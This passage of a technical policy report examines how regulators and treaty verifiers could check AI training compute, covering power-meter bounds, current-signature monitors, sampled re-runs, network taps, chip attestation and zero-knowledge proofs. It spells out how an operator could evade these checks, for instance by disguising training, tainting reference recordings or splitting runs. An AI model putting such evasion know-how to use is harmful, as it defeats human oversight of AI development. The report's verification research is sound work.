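s = (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_covert

b = overhead range ÷ (r_covert × capacity).

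Covert work also takes time. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If the covert work uses a number format that the chip processes γ times as fast as the declared one, at most (1 − h)γ fits in the remaining time. The smaller limit applies:

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ].

More declared work gives the operator more energy to hide behind but less time to use it. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet, at h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), and there

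β = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ).

### The result for an A100

The researchers assumed that the verifier had confirmed that the declared work ran, and that it used 16-bit numbers. This narrowed the energy per declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest covert operation, on 8-bit numbers, used 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. With the A100's peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers,

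s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10^−12 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 0.26.

The A100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, so γ = 2 and

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16.

The meter reading is therefore consistent with more covert operations than the chip could have executed in the whole period using 16-bit numbers. The result exceeds 1 because the covert work uses the faster number format.

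The worst case is when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. Above that level, time is the only limit, and the verifier could calculate that limit from the chip's specifications without a meter. At 40 per cent, close to the utilisation Meta reported for Llama 3, the meter lowers the limit only from 1.20 to about 1.12. It helps more when the declared work is light, lowering the limit from 1.80 to about 0.47 at 10 per cent utilisation.

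These figures are upper limits on how much work could be hidden. The covert operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. A single schedule may not be able to combine the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the covert work that uses the least energy. Using the speeds the chip reached in the tests instead of its specified peaks would lower the result to 0.91. The researchers also consider it unrealistic to train a frontier model from scratch in 8-bit integers, and with covert work in 16-bit numbers the limit falls to 0.66. That argument is weaker for newer chips, which also support 8-bit numbers with a fractional part. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in such numbers.

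To find out how much computation an operator could hide, the researchers built pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work. The honest run used values that take a lot of energy to process and then left the chip idle. The cheating run used values that take less energy and put the energy saved into covert 8-bit operations. In one pair, the runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of less than 1 per cent. The most successful schedule hid covert work that used 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the declared work used only 0.216, so the chip ran almost twice as many covert operations as declared ones.

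The true worst case for this chip and set-up therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too large for a meter to enforce a compute limit by itself.

### Getting the limit down to 0.059

The verifier can reduce β by learning more about the work or by making assumptions about what an operator would hide. Doing both reduces it further.

| Added knowledge or assumption | β |
|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 |
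| The verifier knows the clock speed and data location, and re-runs the declared work to measure its energy | 0.34 |
| Covert work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured examples of useful 8-bit work | 0.071 |
| The chip was loaded and working throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work narrows the range between r_high and r_low only if the verifier's chips use nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. The researchers assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three more A100s of the same model matched the first to within 2 to 3 per cent, which supports that assumption for identical chips. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

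The verifier would also need to know the clock speed of the original run, because a chip's voltage changes with its clock. Without this speed, β stays near 1 even after the re-run. The chip could report its own clock speed, the data centre could hold it constant, or an antenna might detect it from outside, but none of these methods is ready to be used against an operator who wants to cheat.

The third row of the table is an assumption about the adversary. The two examples were versions of one layer from a real language model, and they used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. An operator that found a more efficient way to do useful work would have more room for undeclared work than the table suggests.

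Even at 0.059, the operator of a cluster of 100,000 A100s could hide about 5.8 × 10^25 operations in a year, nearly six times the EU's threshold, if that figure applied to every chip. The researchers measured single chips, using the chips' own energy counters, and gave no formula for a whole data centre. A meter on the power supply would also register cooling and conversion losses, which would make β larger.

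### Recognising declared work from its current

A verifier gets much better results by asking only whether a chip is doing its declared work. Kimpson clamped a sensor around a cable powering an H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 readings per second. The software learned what the permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and standing idle) looked like and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of training or disguised workloads.

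It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, for each of five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between training and serving customers, typically within three seconds. Forty-seven of these episodes began while an alarm was already on, so only the other 141 set off a new alarm.

Its single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence about busy chips, because the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of text generation, which produced no false alarms, but with so little data the true rate during generation could be as high as six an hour.

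Recognising the kind of work is easier than measuring its amount because the two tasks use different information. The amount has to be estimated from total energy, which an operator can divide between operations in many ways. The kind of work also shows in the rhythm of the current, since training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. An operator can reduce the energy used per operation without changing that rhythm much. Kimpson's software used 25 measurements of the current's shape and left out its overall size. The declaration makes recognition easier still, because the verifier only has to recognise a short list of permitted patterns and can treat everything else as suspicious.

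With this approach, an alarm gives no operation count. It also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because the software also flagged scientific-style computing and training runs that threw away every update. If 1,000 H100s set off alarms for ten hours, the verifier could conclude only that they had executed at most 3.6 × 10^22 undeclared operations on 16-bit numbers. That would still be useful for compute accounting, which requires knowing how many chip-hours match the declaration.

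### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on recordings of permitted work that the verifier makes on the operator's own chip. Some recordings train the software to recognise permitted work, and others set the level at which it raises an alarm. If the verifier leaves a permitted activity out of either set, the mistake is obvious. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

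Even a little secret training during the recordings that set the monitor's alarm level causes a failure that nobody notices. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 28 minutes of recordings. The monitor then missed every window of one disguise, in which training and inference ran side by side, and raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

A verifier has to test its monitor on work that resembles what an operator might hide. Testing it on ordinary training would not have been enough in this case, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of that training and would have passed. The verifier also has to make sure that no training takes place during the recordings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors review the code while they record, but note that it may be hard to be sure that this is the code actually running.

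References recorded on a single day don't work well on other days, when one flagged 29 per cent of honest text generation in a rough check. The study used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It did not test the diluted form of LoRA training that earlier detectors had missed most often. An operator that serves many models would have to record far more permitted patterns, and each one added would make it easier for hidden work to resemble permitted work.

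### Re-running a sample of the work

The verifier can repeat some of the declared work to check that it produced the declared result, which a familiar pattern of current does not prove. If a developer keeps its code, data, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the verifier can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the result matches. For inference, it can rerun a sample of prompts.

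The verifier needs only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false and it checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a run of 10^26 operations consists of 100,000 segments of 10^21 operations each. Re-running 300 of them takes 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3 per cent of the original compute. If 1 per cent of the segments were false, the verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent were false, it would have to re-run about 3,000 segments, or 3 per cent of the run, to have the same chance.

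This calculation assumes that a re-run exposes every false segment it covers. An operator might join records from different runs, which would leave only a few segments that don't fit. Random sampling would probably miss those, so the verifier would also need a test that takes little compute and can be run on every segment, such as checking whether the model has memorised the data it had just trained on. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited testing of such defences, and that an operator might find new ways around them. Some defences also require training data to be in random order, which doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training.

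Under compute accounting, an operator that understates a training run also has to overstate some permitted work to account for the missing chip-hours. It could claim to have repeated a job more often than it did, or submit a program containing unnecessary calculations that it never ran. A verifier can look for duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues consider unnecessary calculations much harder to detect.

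The verifier needs a place to re-run the computation, but the records include the developer's code and model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both sides trust, though they call this "a tall order" between rival states. They estimate that the method would take one to five years to develop.

### Results that don't repeat exactly

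An honest re-run can also give a different answer, because chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. In one common 16-bit format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips usually add in a more precise format, so real differences are much smaller, but they can build up over many training steps. The order can change with the type of chip, the software, the number of requests processed together, or which part of a calculation finishes first.

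A verifier could accept small differences in results, but an operator might hide something within that tolerance. The verifier could instead require exactly repeatable results, though Baker and colleagues warn that this might be expensive. One existing system gets identical results from different NVIDIA chips by fixing the order of additions and using 32-bit numbers. An A100's top speed for standard 32-bit arithmetic is a sixteenth of its top speed with 16-bit numbers, so no developer would want to train a large model that way.

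Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that operators could avoid most of this overhead. They would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how they divided the work among chips. They would also avoid calculations whose order depends on which part finishes first. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, and an operator can log that as a single number. The verifier could then reproduce the rounding in software, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter language model, using a program not yet designed for speed.

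The objection is therefore weaker for inference than for training. Baker and colleagues also think operators can control the randomness in inference with little overhead. For training, they point to experiments in which the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, so a statistical comparison might be enough. But a hidden run on thousands of chips over several months would be a much harder test than those experiments.

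### Tapping the network

Re-running the declared work shows that it produces the declared result, but not that it ran on a particular cluster at a particular time. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, could tie the work to that cluster and time. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to record their traffic.

The best place for a tap would be between individual chips, but those connections carry about a terabyte per second and are very hard to modify. Connections between servers are slower and easier to reach, though tapping them reveals less. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect a tap to keep only random samples or process the data as it arrives.

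In Cankaya's design, the tap sends the verifier only a hash of the data, a short string of characters that changes if any of the data changes. The operator keeps the data or makes sure it can be reproduced. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers repeat the work and report whether it matches the declaration. To change its account, the operator would have to find different data with the same hashes, which is practically impossible.

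The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so the tap needs to record only the fairly small amount of data that enters and leaves the group. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so the verifier would have to either put the whole cluster behind one set of taps or monitor the much faster connections inside it.

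Taps also work only if the operator can't send data around them, for example by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such channels to very low speeds is more realistic than blocking them completely. The design is still a working draft, and nobody has yet built one important part, a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic using fixed circuits instead of software. A similar proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), states that preventing undeclared computing resources is outside its scope. Taps therefore don't remove the need for a complete inventory of chips.

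A failed match could result from a hardware fault or an error in the checking software as well as from a false declaration, so it would not prove cheating. False accusations could soon destroy a treaty if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if it accepted every technical excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, and to test the system first to learn which faults are common.

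## Chips that sign their own counts, and proofs of training

A verifier would need less equipment of its own in the data centre if the operator's machines could report their work in a form the operator couldn't change. Some researchers want each chip to sign its readings cryptographically. Others want the developer to prove that a model came from the declared training run. Nobody has yet done either for a frontier model.

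### How a chip signs a reading

Attestation relies on two linked keys, which are long numbers. The private key creates signatures. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues describe the process:

1. A security module in the device creates both keys and keeps the private one. The verifier receives the public key before any measurement takes place.
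2. The device measures its own state, for example by recording which firmware it has loaded. Ideally this happens in a sealed area that the owner's software can't reach.
3. The security module signs the measurement with the private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the message.

To meter compute, the chip would add a count to the signed message, such as the number of clock cycles it had worked. It would also add a fresh random number from the verifier, so that an old message could not be passed off as new.

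NVIDIA's H100 already has many of the parts needed to sign its own counts. Ansari describes keys that NVIDIA fuses into each chip at manufacture, a start-up check on the firmware's signature, and signed reports that a sealed area on the server's main processor verifies. But sealed mode switches off the performance counters, so a signed count of operations would probably need a separate, protected meter.

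### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose an H100 returns a signed message that it executed 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a week, which is 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. A valid signature shows that the message came from the device with the signing key and that nobody altered it in transit.

The count can still be wrong, because a signature doesn't verify the measurement itself. If the meter was set for 16-bit numbers while the chip used 8-bit ones, the true figure could be 4.8 × 10^20. An operator with 10,000 chips could also hand over genuine reports from only 8,000 of them, which is why O'Gara and colleagues want verifiers to know exactly which chips make up a cluster. And a chip that spent three days on one model and four on another reports a single total, which doesn't show how much compute went to each.

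A signature proves which chip signed a count only while the chip's private key stays secret, because anyone who copied the key could sign any count in that chip's name. The verifier also has to know that the public key belongs to a real chip, and typically relies on the manufacturer for the list of genuine keys.

### A count that follows the data

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a way to attribute operations to a model when thousands of chips work on it together. Each chip gets an "interlock", a trusted component that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. They assume that each interlock already has a reliable count of its own chip's operations, from performance counters, power readings or the code the chip runs. Their design combines these counts but does not correct inaccurate ones.

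It works as follows:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new session number for its chip and sets the count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. For a chip already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

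Two chips are enough to show why the log lists every chip separately.

| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A executes 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B executes 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The result now on chip A depends on 3,000 operations, which matches the total in A's log. If each chip had kept only a running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reached 5,000.

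Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each session number and 12 for each count, so a log covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes. They consider that insignificant beside the gigabytes chips usually exchange. The log would matter more for short messages, making a 100-megabyte message 30 per cent longer, but they suggest that intermediate machines could summarise groups of chips.

A chip may also keep computing while it sends data, so the interlock adds an allowance to the count in advance and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds that allowance. The allowances don't accumulate from chip to chip, because each receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

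### One large run declared as several

A developer might train one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but declare three unrelated runs of 4 × 10^25. The second run has to start from the first run's weights, which leave the first cluster with a signed certificate containing the log. The second run's count therefore starts at 4 × 10^25, and the third's ends at 1.2 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

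The developer could throw the certificate away, but the weights would then enter the next cluster as unexplained outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest admitting such data if an auditor has inspected it, confirmed that people produced it and signed its hash, or else after a wait of perhaps three months from when an auditor first recorded the hash. If each run could use at most 10^26 operations, they estimate that reaching 10^27 through successive runs would take at least 30 months.

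Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter immediately, and the log would record how much came in. The 16-bit weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would be hard to bring in this way because they take up about 810 gigabytes.

The log counts every operation that could have influenced the result, while the EU counts a slightly different set. A distilled student model's log would include its teacher's training, which the EU exempts. The log may also miss work that the EU includes, such as failed attempts at synthetic data, if the chip never sends the output. A regulator would still need the developer's explanation to work out the legal total from the log.

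### How ready the hardware is

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. These are some of the ratings:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Counting operations on the chip, attesting to a whole workload, proof of training | Needs research and development |
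| Training that starts only when several parties have signed | Speculative |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. A domestic regulator can do a good deal with billing records, because cloud companies are subject to its laws. Rival states have no such intermediary and would need counts and proofs that stay reliable even if the chips' owner tries to falsify them. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so a few may be too low.

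Scale is one obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that NVIDIA's sealed mode worked only within a single server, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of servers.

Time is another, because a manufacturer can't add a new circuit to an existing chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the transition would therefore finish between 2030 and 2035. Meanwhile, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, factories are making more and more chips without these features.

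That makes additions to existing machines attractive. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can be replaced without touching the AI chip. They think an outside project with $10 million to $100 million could deploy a version in two to four years if it fitted easily into current data centres. But data that chips exchange inside the same server would not pass through the card, so the log would have to cover the server as one unit or include those counts from another source.

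Most of the other options depend on the manufacturer, which keeps its designs secret and is the only party able to sign new firmware. Outsiders can struggle to find out even what is feasible. For example, the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would require a way to check where exported AI chips end up. NVIDIA's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. The bill would not provide a compute meter, because the mechanism only has to show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems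 With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

### Tampering, and keys that age

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several current attestation systems. An operator that owns its chips has that access for years, and most existing security components were designed to protect the owner from outsiders rather than to stop the owner from tampering.

For this reason Petrie and Aarne propose to put the chips in tamper-evident enclosures. Such an enclosure shows an inspector that someone has broken in, though it may not keep a determined attacker out. That is enough for checking past work, because an operator that fears discovery has a reason to leave the enclosure alone. Preventing future misuse would require an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in, which is harder to build.

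Inspectors could examine a random sample. If an operator had opened 500 of 10,000 enclosures and the inspectors checked 100, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they recognised every opened enclosure they saw. With only ten opened enclosures, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Missing so few matters for the log because, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, a few compromised devices could pass training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

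Enclosures also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip and allow for repairs. Each replacement of a faulty chip would give someone a legitimate reason to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would borrow seals and cameras from nuclear inspections, but they note that people have apparently defeated some of the older seals. They think a basic version could be ready in one to three years.

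Signatures can also be forged if the mathematics behind them is broken. In December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency urged a faster move to methods that resist quantum computers. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) replies that the agency had recommended the same alternatives before, so the wording doesn't settle the matter.

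If Valsorda is right, someone could eventually forge the signatures of any device that relies on those curves. Software can switch to another signature method, but Ansari notes that a chip with the old method built into its circuits needs replacing. One design that Ansari reviews has built-in elliptic-curve circuits and stores public keys in permanent memory.

### Proof of training

Unlike a signed count, which starts from the chip, a proof of training starts from the finished model and shows that a particular sequence of calculations produced it. Ansari traces the idea to Jia and colleagues, who had the developer save copies of the weights and a record of the data used, so that a verifier could repeat parts of the training. Shavit later added a role for the chips, whose firmware would hash the weights in memory from time to time and store the hashes or send them to the verifier.

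Inspectors would then collect hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for them. The number of algorithmic operations follows from the model's size and the number of tokens in that record. Because the hashes already exist, the developer can't invent a smaller run afterwards without finding different weights that produce the same hashes. The method has the same drawbacks as other re-runs, including the need for a computer both sides trust. Shavit left the design of an efficient and provably secure protocol to future work.

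### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that one training step on secret data changed a secret model exactly as the declared method requires, without a trusted computer having to see the model.

Until now, cost has ruled out proving a training run this way. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that a proof would multiply the cost of a run by about 500,000, from $100 million to $50 trillion, for example. One existing system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Existing systems also replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that ran.

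The three researchers propose to prove only a sample of the training calculations. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its method, data and starting weights. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step, and a network tap hashes the traffic between servers. The auditor reveals which steps it has chosen only after all these hashes are final. The developer then repeats the chosen calculations and produces a proof that they match the hashes.

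Each proof can also include a running total of operations and fail if the total exceeds a declared maximum. The count for each step comes from the declared method, so the total covers algorithmic operations but not work that the chips repeated.

| Cost for a run like Llama 3.1 405B | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
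| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Answering the auditor's challenges | About 0.3% | Estimated |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the total as a single-digit percentage and give a range of about 2 to 10 per cent. Most of the saving comes from proving only a sample of the steps. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. An auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would almost certainly notice if 1 per cent of the steps were false, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single false step.

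A developer that wants to hide compute has to falsify far more than one step, which makes its task harder. Suppose it trains on α times as much data as it declared. A share 1/α of the steps then uses declared data, and the chance that Q random checks expose the rest is

1 − α^(−Q).

Seven checks give a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that used twice the data it declared, and 49 checks give the same chance if it used 10 per cent more than it declared. Undeclared training steps would show up as extra exchanges on the network tap. The researchers estimate that the proofs needed to check only a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

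### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, but they list thirteen problems in the way. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's backward pass in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

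The hardware poses other problems. The tap needs to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and it can't monitor traffic between chips in the same server. Chips also make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and an auditor would have to distinguish these from cheating. For large models that split single matrix multiplications among the chips in a server, the settings that make results repeatable cut the speed of communication between those chips by 64 per cent or more. The researchers hope to avoid this slowdown with new software.

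The basic design also covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Sparse models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres remain open problems. The design would therefore exclude DeepSeek-V3, which is sparse, and the reasoning training that now adds so much to a model's abilities. The overhead estimate is promising, but it applies to a kind of training that makes up a shrinking part of frontier development.

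Even a complete proof would cover only the declared run. The basic protocol fixes the starting weights but doesn't prove where they came from, so a developer could start from a model it had already partly trained, and the proof would include only the later operations. Petrie and Aarne's log would record the earlier training if it had also run on chips with interlocks. Neither method would reveal a second model being trained on chips unknown to the verifier, so compute accounting and a complete inventory of chips would still be necessary.

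## What unreliable counts mean for laws, company commitments and treaties

Protected meters and proofs of training are still years away, so any rule made now has to work with counts that may be mistaken or falsified. How much error a rule can tolerate depends on how much harm an error would do. If a developer uses a false count to avoid publishing a safety document, the public loses some information, which an investigation may later recover. But when a state uses one to train a model that a treaty forbids, the other parties may find out only after the model exists.

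### A law that only sorts developers

A threshold that merely decides who owes further duties can tolerate a good deal of error. Suppose that developers' models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and that every developer understates its total by 30 per cent. A threshold of 10^26 would then miss the models whose true totals lie between 10^26 and 1.43 × 10^26. Their share of all the models is

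log₁₀(1.43) ÷ 2 ≈ 8 per cent.

The delay would also be short. If the compute used in a developer's largest runs grows fourfold a year, understating it by 30 per cent delays the developer's duties by about three months.

California's SB 53 is close to this kind of law. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls its approach "very light-touch". A company that lied to avoid producing the documents the law requires would gain little and could lose investors or customers.

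According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both its revenue and compute thresholds. A company could therefore escape them by lying about compute alone. But auditors already check companies' revenue, so the state knows which few companies to watch. Seferis and Fist say that if one of these companies rents its chips and splits a run to stay under the compute threshold, its cloud provider could probably detect it.

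Laws that rely on developers' declarations can be hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most frameworks protect whistleblowers but New York's RAISE Act does not, so New York may not be able to rely on them. It also notes that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers. The bill, which never became law, would have given the state a second source for the count.

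Liability also needs a statement that someone can prove false. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report an operation count, so a developer that wrongly treats its model as exempt may never have put a number in writing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a federal framework proposed by an AI developer. Liability for severe harms is meant to give the other duties force, but the proposal states it only as a principle and leaves threshold definitions and measurement methods largely unspecified.

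Some observers also worry that companies will stay just below the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Doing so is lawful, but it makes errors in estimating compute matter more. If many honest developers stop at 9.5 × 10^25, a regulator whose estimates are off by 10 per cent can't distinguish them from a developer that used 1.04 × 10^26 and lied.

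False counts would do more serious harm by weakening the evidence about AI risks that SB 53 is meant to produce for later laws. That evidence is supposed to help with what Ziosi and co-authors, in the Carnegie report of November 2026, call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. A developer can keep a model out of the evidence by reporting a false count, and has most reason to do so when the model's safety record is embarrassing. Legislators would then be learning from a sample that excludes the least honest companies.

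Ziosi and co-authors say California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, and they want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. A modest change to the law would fix much of the problem with counts. It would require developers to submit a signed estimate with its method, punish knowingly false estimates and make developers keep their logs, so that an investigator would have something to check. The EU already requires the estimate and the method. With these changes, declarations are probably good enough for a law whose threshold only triggers disclosure, but they would not be good enough for a ban on training above the threshold.

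### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes what appears to be the same draft, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that his staff had written the text after requests from congressional offices, that they had gone beyond their task, and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

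David Sacks, the most prominent critic, wrote that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, as EconoTimes reports, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems.

The hundredfold gap is doubtful. Anthropic has since stated that most of the models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed line. Raising the line to 10^26, as in California, would leave those models out. But the statement also supports part of Sacks's complaint. It suggests that models well behind the frontier may use nearly as much compute as some models at the frontier, in which case no single number would separate the two groups cleanly.

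One advantage of a lower threshold when counts are unreliable is that leading laboratories would find it harder to evade. A laboratory with a model at 8 × 10^25 operations would have to understate its total by almost 88 per cent to get below 10^25, and a lie that large is hard to maintain. The difficult cases would be start-ups near the threshold, which have less money for record-keeping and whose models matter less. Adding a revenue test like California's would exempt most of them.

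Congress can't tell how many models would fall above or below any proposed compute threshold, because few developers publish their counts. Sacks relies on a round number for the whole frontier, and Anthropic makes a general statement about its own models. So poor information about compute is already affecting the choice of threshold, before anyone has had to comply with it.

### Company commitments and compute disclosures

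Some companies and researchers want to slow the development of more capable AI, an approach they call pacing. A promise to slow down is worth little if competitors can't check it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and holds these views with "medium" confidence.

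Dean and Larsen would take the figures from their proposed database of each company's computing jobs. AI software and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen illustrate such a report with an invented company.

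| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean very rapid progress once AI systems do AI research themselves. A company would not have to leave its chips idle, because it could use the compute taken from research to earn money from customers.

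According to Lifland, an auditor has to verify two things: that the compute it can see was used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute hidden elsewhere. Random samples help with the first. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, each report would describe about 30 projects classed as not improving capabilities, which the company would choose at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 per cent of the compute in that class were really capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appeared would be

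1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent.

At 2 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent for a single report but approaches certainty over a year of reports. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description. Transcripts would help, but the log would omit them for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data.

Much depends on how the classes are defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies rename or adjust their activities to escape it. Classing all of a company's work as capabilities work would meet that requirement, but they reject this option because they think companies should be free to spend their remaining compute on safety and on serving the public. Instead, they count doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly including harmless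 work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI progress.

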